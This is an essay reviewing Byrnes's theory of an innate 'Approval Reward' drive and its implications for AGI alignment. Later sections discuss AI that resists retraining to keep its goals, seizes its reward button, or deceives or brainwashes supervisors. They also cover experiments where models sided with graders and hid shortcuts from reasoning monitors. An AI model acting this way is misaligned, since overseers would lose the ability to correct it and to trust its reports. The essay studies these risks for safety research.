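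He describes the habit as an addiction that almost the whole species shares, and suggests that people may indulge it "10,000 times a day". That figure is a guess, and he writes only "thousands" in his next post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025). Counting would be difficult because people may not notice that they are imagining an onlooker. When someone important to Byrnes compliments one of his posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he only recently concluded that he was imagining this person enjoying each paragraph. The explanation is plausible, but people's own reports can neither confirm nor refute the theory if they can imagine an audience without noticing.

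One reader compared the idea with *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), in which Adam Smith argues that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and judge themselves through an imagined "impartial spectator". The two ideas are closely similar, but Byrnes's spectator has the tastes of one's friends and idols, so it is not impartial.

### Where punishment comes from

Byrnes extends his account from following norms to enforcing them. If my friends admire honesty, criticizing a liar will help them associate me with honesty. A reader objected that this works only if people already know that punishing an act signals disapproval. In a group where nobody had ever punished a liar, the first person to do so could not expect approval for it, so nobody would start and nobody could learn the pattern by example. Approval might keep punishment going, but something else must have started it.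 Sympathy for victims could explain why people punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as bad taste in clothes.

Byrnes welcomed the objection and proposed a two-step answer. Punishment begins with ordinary conflicts of interest. For example, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents must choose one. Beth's lobbying makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's friend-or-enemy parameter for Beth moves towards "enemy". If it moves far enough, Alice will become angry and want to punish her. Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that people get angry at those they think are behaving badly.

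This shared knowledge gives people a new reason to punish. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who likes honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will infer that Carol shares her values. Carol expects this, so the idea of getting angry at Ella seems good to her. She may work herself up into real anger, or just act as if she were angry. The same could happen if Doris likes baggy jeans and Ella wears the wrong kind.

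Byrnes says he has not worked out in detail how Beth's preference turns her into an enemy. The reader found his answer plausible but wanted this part explained. It matters because people often frustrate each other without becoming enemies, and Byrnes has not yet explained when frustration does make them enemies.

Punishment may also begin in a simpler way. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, points out that humans and other animals tend to like familiar things and usually find unexpected events unpleasant. A child who sees someone behaving oddly feels bad and becomes less friendly towards that person. This discourages unusual behaviour, even if the child has no idea of a rule and no intention to punish. It would explain why people punish even harmless oddities. In a study by Roberts and colleagues (2017), which Heyes cites, children aged 4 to 13 learned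 that a certain kind of music was common within a group. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, giving reasons such as "that's not allowed".

Heyes's mechanism could start the process, and Byrnes's could explain why people keep punishing in front of others. Players in laboratory games will pay to punish someone who has cheated a third person. But Heyes reports that in more natural experiments, Western participants seldom do so when nobody is watching. She suggests that the games exaggerate the motive because the experimenter is always watching and the players want to please or impress. Carol would behave this way. The difference also suggests that the approval of an imagined audience is often too weak to outweigh a real loss.

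### Whether the drive is innate

Byrnes believes that Approval Reward is innate because approval-seeking starts early in life, appears reliably and varies in strength from person to person. People also keep caring about approval when they know it will bring them nothing else. A reader of an older post objected that Byrnes was counting both the universality and the variability of status-seeking as evidence. Byrnes replied that hunger, too, exists in every culture and is stronger in some people than in others.

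Byrnes also relies on a general rule about learning. If someone wants to do something, either doing it has regularly brought reward within a second or so, or they are consciously pursuing some further goal. People trying to please a friend are rarely thinking about the long-term benefits of status, so he concludes that the reward must be immediate.

A reader of *6 reasons* suggested that approval-seeking might instead be a rational rule of thumb. Nobody can calculate the consequences of every act, so doing what the community approves of is a sensible default. For example, a diner might tip at a restaurant they will never revisit because, for all they know, the waiter will save them from a mugger later that day. Byrnes doubted that an agent without the drive would reliably come to behave as if it had one, because intelligent agents learn when to drop a rule. He usually wears boots in the snow,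 but because he understands why this is wise, he can tell when to go without them. If people valued approval only as a means to other ends, they would stop caring about it whenever it was useless, but many seem unable to.

Another reader asked why evolution would favour such a drive. Byrnes answered that humans are often poor at acting on long-term plans. People who cannot feel pain can be very careless about injuries, even when they know they will suffer later. Similarly, someone who simply wants to fit in may gain more allies than someone who has to remember that allies are useful.

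Heyes's article poses a more serious challenge, although she does not discuss Byrnes. She criticizes the theory that humans inherit mental machinery specialized for norms, and argues that neither universality nor early appearance shows that a trait is innate. Societies facing similar problems may find similar solutions, and young children have many chances to learn from adults' reactions. Early appearance is good evidence of innateness only if the child could not yet have learned the behaviour. People can also learn to enjoy an action for its own sake. A Victorian child might at first stand when an adult entered the room because this earned attention and smiles. After enough repetition, the feeling of standing up would itself become rewarding.

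By this standard, the early and reliable appearance of approval-seeking is weak evidence. But Byrnes and Heyes disagree less than they may seem to. Byrnes claims only that people inherit a reward, not norms or a special way of reasoning about them, and Heyes accepts that evolution made humans more sensitive to social rewards. The philosopher Haggeo Cadenas defends a related view in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* (2023). He argues that approval and disapproval have acted as rewards and punishments since early in human history, and so began the transmission of norms. For instance, a scolding can teach someone to avoid poisonous mushrooms far more safely than eating one. Cadenas thinks general learning abilities can explain how people come to find approval rewarding, whereas Byrnes attributes this to a dedicated circuit.

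Byrnes and Heyes differ most clearly over what happens when approval stops. In Byrnes's theory, the Victorian child's pleasure in standing up should fade unless real or imagined approval continues, because desires last only while they predict reward. Heyes thinks habit can keep the behaviour going. Researchers could withdraw the smiles and see whether the child still stood up, but would struggle to rule out imagined approval.

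### Sociopathy

Byrnes believes that sociopaths feel little or no Approval Reward, and he suggests that low arousal is the root cause. Arousal scales the output of the compassion / spite circuit, so low arousal would weaken all four of its rewards. In the toy formula, a boss's moderate unhappiness gives a reward of −0.4 when arousal is 0.8, but only −0.05 when it is 0.1. Hunger and most other drives do not depend on arousal in this way, so they would have their normal strength.

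This could explain an observation by the psychologist Martha Stout, who spent almost 25 years listening to patients describe the sociopaths who had harmed them. She considers "the pity play" the best clue to whom not to trust. One example is a husband who routinely beats his wife and then sits with his head in his hands, moaning that he cannot control himself. Seeking pity is a good way to obtain favours, but it lowers a person's prestige. Most people hate that loss, while someone with very weak Approval Reward would not mind it.

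In May 2026, Byrnes added that at least some sociopaths seem to lack a strong, stable sense of self. He thinks this is because they seldom imagine how they look to others, or get little reward from doing so. More tentatively, he suggests that people with narcissistic personality disorder have the opposite trait, an unusually strong arousal response to attention, which makes both praise and criticism hard to ignore.

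Sociopaths do sometimes pursue status. Byrnes replies that they may want prestige for what it can get them, and that some may have a strong drive for dominance. Both suggestions are reasonable, but together they would let the theory fit almost any pattern of status-seeking. A rival explanation is that sociopaths' disregard for norms might come partly from a failure to learn them. Heyes cites evidence that psychopaths, a group that overlaps with the people Byrnes describes, have impaired learning in general.

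### Approval when nobody is watching

Suppose Alice could read the diary of Bob, an important friend, with no chance of being caught. Byrnes expects Approval Reward to discourage her at least slightly, and at least in the short term, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which somebody caught her, and even a weak resemblance can make the act feel wrong. Knowing she is safe does not immediately remove the feeling, just as someone sitting on a sealed box may still be anxious about the giant spider inside. If Alice reads the diary anyway, the same reaction could make her feel guilty in private.

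Heyes also thinks guilt makes people less dependent on others to enforce norms, and calls it a form of self-punishment. But she thinks the raw feeling is merely unpleasant, and that people learn from their culture to experience it as guilt. Neither account implies that people will always follow their conscience. Byrnes says the effect may be very small, and he expects people to break some norms when they are confident of getting away with it.

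People can avoid disapproval the same ways they avoid feeling sympathy, such as by not paying attention or coming to see the critic as an enemy. Someone whose friends dislike their hobby may stop mentioning it, or drift away and find friends who think it is cool.

One reader of *6 reasons* reported deliberately replacing the vague, imagined person whose approval they sought with a type of fictional character they chose. They began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and the deaths of loved ones barely affected them. The reader called the outcome "a mess". A single anecdote is weak evidence, but this one fits the theory, in which people can seek approval from almost anyone.

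Powerful people can more easily choose a real audience of flatterers, and Approval Reward makes this pleasant. Approval Reward can also turn frank subordinates into flatterers, because approval from important people matters most. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt an unusually strong urge to please and impress them.

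### Whether the concept explains too much

Some readers of *6 reasons* thought Byrnes was stretching the concept of Approval Reward. He had argued that someone saving up for a car usually keeps going because saving makes them proud now. One reader replied that a concept this broad could explain a huge range of actions that other drives explain better, and could not see how its predictions differed from a rival theory's. Another thought progress towards a goal might feel good in itself, and gave the example of their ageing parents, who had taken up exercise only partly for their child's approval.

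Byrnes agreed that Approval Reward is only one of dozens of innate drives and that the others can motivate plans too. A hungry person may drive off to buy food despite being embarrassed about it. Someone else defended him by saying the important question is how often and how strongly approval motivates people. That is a better question, but nobody has measured either. Researchers could start with cases like saving for a car, by checking whether people save less when they have to keep the plan secret from their friends. Even then, someone who kept saving might be enjoying imagined praise.

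## What the theory implies for the design of AGI

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI want what its makers intend, disagree about how hard the job will be. Pessimists expect powerful AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly. Optimists answer that people seldom behave like that, and neither do today's large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Byrnes is a pessimist, but he thinks his side has never properly explained why people are different. In *6 reasons*, he attributes the difference to Approval Reward. Optimists tacitly expect future AI to have something like it, pessimists tacitly expect that it won't, and Byrnes thinks many of their other disagreements follow from this one. He offers this as an explanation of the dispute and says it does not settle who is right.

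### How wanting something can come to seem good

People have preferences about their own desires. For example, someone may want sweets and wish they didn't. Byrnes describes three ways that wanting X could seem good to an agent. First, wanting X usually leads to getting X, so anyone who likes X has a reason to go on wanting it. Second, other people may detect the desire and react to it, since few people hide their intentions perfectly. Third, the agent's own reward function may respond to its thoughts, so that the thought of wanting X is itself rewarding. Approval Reward works mostly in this third way, and Byrnes thinks it produces most human preferences about desires. Pessimists usually picture an AI that has only the first mechanism, so its preferences about its desires would simply match the desires themselves.

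Suppose an AGI of that sort wants to cure cancer, and its engineers plan to retrain it to design furniture. The AGI can foresee that it would stop working on cancer and more patients would die, so its present desire gives it a reason to resist. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because almost any goal gives an agent reason to keep that goal and gain power. Byrnes doubts that many rounds of retraining would make the AGI more relaxed about the next one, because it would judge each new change by whatever it wanted at the time.

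A student who planned to be a banker and becomes a nurse will probably feel that she has grown. Her friends admire people who are open to change, so thinking of herself changing course brings Approval Reward, and nothing in that reward pushes her to protect her old ambition. The approval is selective, since people praise growth but dread brainwashing. Byrnes jokes that we call the same process enculturation when it happens to us and brainwashing when it happens to others.

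His claim about saving for a car depends on timing. Someone who gives up restaurant meals for three months to buy a car seems to be making a sacrifice now for a reward later. Reinforcement learning usually handles such delays with a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of waiting:

present value = reward × (discount factor)^(number of steps)

With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99 per day, a car 90 days away keeps about 40 per cent of its value, and a medical career 15 years away keeps about one part in 10^24. Yet 18-year-olds take chemistry classes because they want to become doctors. Byrnes argues that a factor closer to 1 would still not explain this. An 18-year-old has never been a doctor, so no past reward for being one can have trained the habit of taking those classes.

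Byrnes concludes that something must reward each step as it happens, and that this is almost always pride. Someone saving for a car tells friends about the plan, or imagines telling them, and the pleasure outweighs missing dinner that evening. But thinking about the car could also feel good that evening, so the argument from timing shows that there is an immediate reward but not how much of it is social.

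If Byrnes is right, people rarely take the first step of a plan when nobody would admire that step, and others are suspicious when someone does. He cites earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money. Outsiders tended to assume that people who said they were doing this were lying and just wanted the perks, and he thinks the practice spread because a community grew up that admired it. An AGI without Approval Reward would routinely take such steps if it expected them to work.

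*6 reasons* traces four more intuitions to Approval Reward. People feel that the desires they endorse come from somewhere nobler than their urges, but an AGI without Approval Reward would have only ordinary desires, and reflection would only help it pursue them. People think it natural to stop "helping" someone who dislikes the help, but such an AGI would defer only when deferring served its goals. People expect norms and institutions to be mostly self-enforcing, and Byrnes thinks this works because about 99 per cent of humans are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms. People also consider it an aberration to treat others as machinery to exploit, but he thinks an intelligent planner without social drives would do so by default.

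### Three kinds of AGI

Byrnes's forecast depends on how engineers build AGI. LLMs learn largely by imitating human writing, and humans have Approval Reward, so LLMs show some of the behaviour it produces. Pessimists argue that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models grow more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect LLMs to become AGI.

Byrnes expects AGI to come from reinforcement-learning agents, which will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and nearly all existing reward functions respond only to outward behaviour. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following them, but would take no pride in doing so. If the robot could see the button, it would want someone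 to press the button and might eventually seize it. Some prominent researchers are pursuing agents of this general kind. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

The remaining case is the idealised utility maximiser of AI theory, which scores every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected score. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward cannot fit such an agent under the usual assumptions, because the score usually depends on how the world turns out, while the pride that Approval Reward produces depends on what the agent is thinking now. A theorist could define a score that included the agent's thoughts, but an agent with that score would be a different kind from the one pessimists normally discuss.

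### Whether ruthlessness is the default

Byrnes defends his pessimism in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The optimist says that almost none of the minds we have met, human or LLM, are ruthless sociopaths, so anyone who expects ASI to be one needs a positive argument. Byrnes agrees that this is "a very specific and strange thing" to expect.

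Byrnes argues that an AI able to run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences could not do so by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. He sees two possible explanations. The AI could imitate skilled people, which brings human decency along with the skill. Or it could be consequentialist, meaning that it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Because the search selects whatever works, "it is good if the human is happy" may lead to drugging the human, and "lying is bad" becomes "getting caught lying is bad". Byrnes says that people who built such systems before LLMs became dominant saw this constantly.

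Byrnes thinks an AI cannot get far beyond what humans already know by imitation. He therefore expects that either some other kind of AI will reach superintelligence or engineers will modify LLMs to draw on consequentialism. In both cases, he expects the AI to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

A reader of *6 reasons* thought engineers could avoid this problem, since they already build sophisticated systems that don't behave like ruthless maximisers. The reader considered the history of controllable engineering a better guide than analogies with humans. Byrnes replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and single-mindedly pursues victory. He said nobody knows how to reach superhuman Go without producing such a maximiser.

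A commenter on the February dialogue raised a case that is harder for Byrnes to answer. Humans are also consequentialists, but their social instincts restrain them. An LLM that imitated people closely enough, including how they plan and learn, might become the same kind of consequentialist and remain one as it improved.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which engineers seal millions of LLMs in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then open it to see whether they have built new sciences, as humanity did with no outside teacher. The LLMs would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so the choice would have to depend on results. Over the centuries, what they had learned by imitating people would matter less and less. He also doubts that LLMs can copy human learning. He thinks an LLM can imitate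 Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the way Joe changes during that month.

This is a good argument that lasting progress requires selection by results. It is less clear that such selection must remove kindness, since compassion survived thousands of years of it in human civilisation. But on Byrnes's theory, compassion survived because genes rebuild the same circuit in every new brain. The LLMs in the box would have no equivalent mechanism unless someone supplied one, so the optimist needs to explain what would keep renewing their good behaviour.

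### Language models and the mathematics of 2026

Byrnes has not changed his mind about LLMs. His annual plan, *My AGI safety research*, described the brain's main learning algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs" in December 2025, and the next edition used the same words on 4 December 2026 (Byrnes, 2026). Between the two, he did regret having said that LLMs would "plateau", because they might keep improving at some tasks while remaining bad at others that matter more, much as chess engines improve every year without threatening to take over the world.

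Mathematical results from late 2026 make this position harder to hold. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, as Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported. In November, both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the famous P ≠ NP problem, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. On a strict reading, these results count against Byrnes's claim in February that LLMs relying on imitation would never work things out "way beyond the human-created training data".

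Byrnes could reply that a computer can check a proof, however deep, whereas his sealed box requires whole new fields of knowledge with nobody outside to check them. He could also say that the models got their skill from reinforcement learning and are no longer mainly imitators. If so, engineers are already adding consequentialism to LLMs, and by his own argument the models should be growing more ruthless. The results therefore weaken his forecast about LLMs more than his warning about ruthlessness.

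*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if AGI needs a new method, progress in LLMs may still be the best guide to when AGI will arrive. If that progress stalled, the leading companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and then carry on. Anyone hoping to design social drives for the new method would have little time.

### Pride as a check on deception

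Byrnes does not endorse Approval Reward as a solution to alignment. He told a reader of *6 reasons* that he has "strong concerns" that it won't work in AGI, though he cannot prove it. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026) explains what he finds promising about Approval Reward, but he told a commenter there that he doesn't have any alignment plan.

The post discusses an old proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for an AI that does only what its human supervisor, as they are now, would approve of. An AI that instead seeks high ratings from the supervisor can raise them by deceiving or brainwashing the supervisor. Under Christiano's proposal, the AI would not carry out a plan to brainwash the supervisor next week, because the supervisor would disapprove of it today. But nobody could inspect every plan, since even a person going about an ordinary day considers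 several per second. The AI would need a learned substitute for the supervisor, whose judgments might differ from the supervisor's.

Byrnes thinks human pride shows that a brain can contain such a substitute. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex could trick Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. The trick would please the real Hugh later, but while planning it, Alex imagines a Hugh who knows about the trick and is appalled, so the plan seems bad to Alex. Byrnes claims only that pride pushes against the deception, and other motives may still outweigh it.

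A commenter worried that an imagined supervisor would know too little to judge advanced work. Byrnes replied that imagined approval can guide how people behave even if the figure they imagine can't judge their technical work. For example, a string theorist may take pride in acting as Jesus would want, although Jesus never evaluated work in string theory.

Approval Reward also makes Alex want to impress the real Hugh in future. This wish is a consequentialist desire, unlike pride, which concerns what Alex is doing now and so gives him little reason to control what happens next year. To fulfil the wish, Alex must survive, keep wanting it and still have access to Hugh, and more power would help with all of these. An AGI with the same wish might seek power for the same reasons. Byrnes lists this among his doubts, and he has not said how a designer could keep the pride without the wish.

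Experiments on current models give some reason to worry about that wish. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted something different from its users or developers, and later versions sided more with the grader. The later versions resemble Byrnes's robot, which wants whatever the person with the button will reward, though the comparison is this reference's own. The result comes from a single run, and the model has nothing like Byrnes's circuit, so it is evidence about ordinary reward and does not test Approval Reward.

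### Rewarding thoughts

A designer who wanted Approval Reward would have to build a reward function that reads the AI's thoughts, which many safety researchers consider a terrible idea. They object that punishing bad thoughts trains an AI partly to have fewer of them and partly to hide them.

Google described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

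Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) agrees that straightforward training of this sort is almost certainly a very bad idea for LLMs. He thinks a brain-like AGI could escape the most obvious version of the problem because, as in the brain, reward would train its desires separately from its beliefs. If the thought-reader looks only at beliefs, reward would not directly train the AGI to disguise them. This reference, not Byrnes, is again applying Google's result to the argument. The result supports his warning about LLMs but cannot show whether his proposed separation would work.

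Byrnes added a correction to the post on 13 February about an AGI that can already deceive in two ways when the detector catches only one of them. If the AGI happens to try the other, it will escape punishment, and reward will strengthen the habit. People do something similar when they avoid thinking about a friend's suffering, so the separation does not fully protect human compassion either.

### Choices for a designer

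An engineer who copied the compassion / spite circuit into an AGI could fix the friend-or-enemy parameter at "friend". In the toy formula, a hated rival's unhappiness would then give −0.4 instead of +0.4, so the AGI could never enjoy anyone's suffering. It also could not escape sympathy by deciding that the sufferer was an enemy, although it could still ignore them or misjudge how they felt.

The change might make an AGI worse at opposing wrongdoers. In Byrnes's account of punishment, people become angry at a wrongdoer when they start to see him as an enemy. An AGI that saw a fraudster as a friend would find his displeasure painful, and might appease him when it ought to stop him. A little spite could make the AGI firmer, but it would also give a powerful machine some desire to hurt people. Spite may not be necessary, because Approval Reward could motivate the AGI to oppose fraud if the people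 it admired wanted it to.

The choice of whom the AGI admires is therefore extremely important. One commenter on the March post asked what would correct the AGI if the approval it imagined drifted away from what is good. Another suggested that it might seek the approval of other AIs, and its values would then drift with theirs. Byrnes has not solved either problem, and the human example is not very reassuring, since people can also change whose approval they seek.

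A reader of *6 reasons* suggested that an AGI might cheat by modifying the part of itself that produces pride, which people cannot easily do, or by fooling the humans whose approval it wanted. Even honest reflection could be risky. Byrnes expects an AGI with Approval Reward to have conflicts between its endorsed desires and its urges, as people do, and to change a great deal as it thinks them over, possibly more than people do because it would have more ways to alter itself.

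Another difficulty is that an AGI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society. The circuit Byrnes proposes learns to recognise stress in other people from the person's own stress, so a machine that had never felt anything like stress would need some substitute. Companies might also leave the drive out if it made their products less competitive.

Safety may not require human-like motives. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, developers could concentrate on making the AI behave reliably in those situations. Byrnes himself does not propose copying human drives exactly. He compares his work to the Wright brothers' study of soaring birds, which taught them a lot although their plane did not look like a bird.
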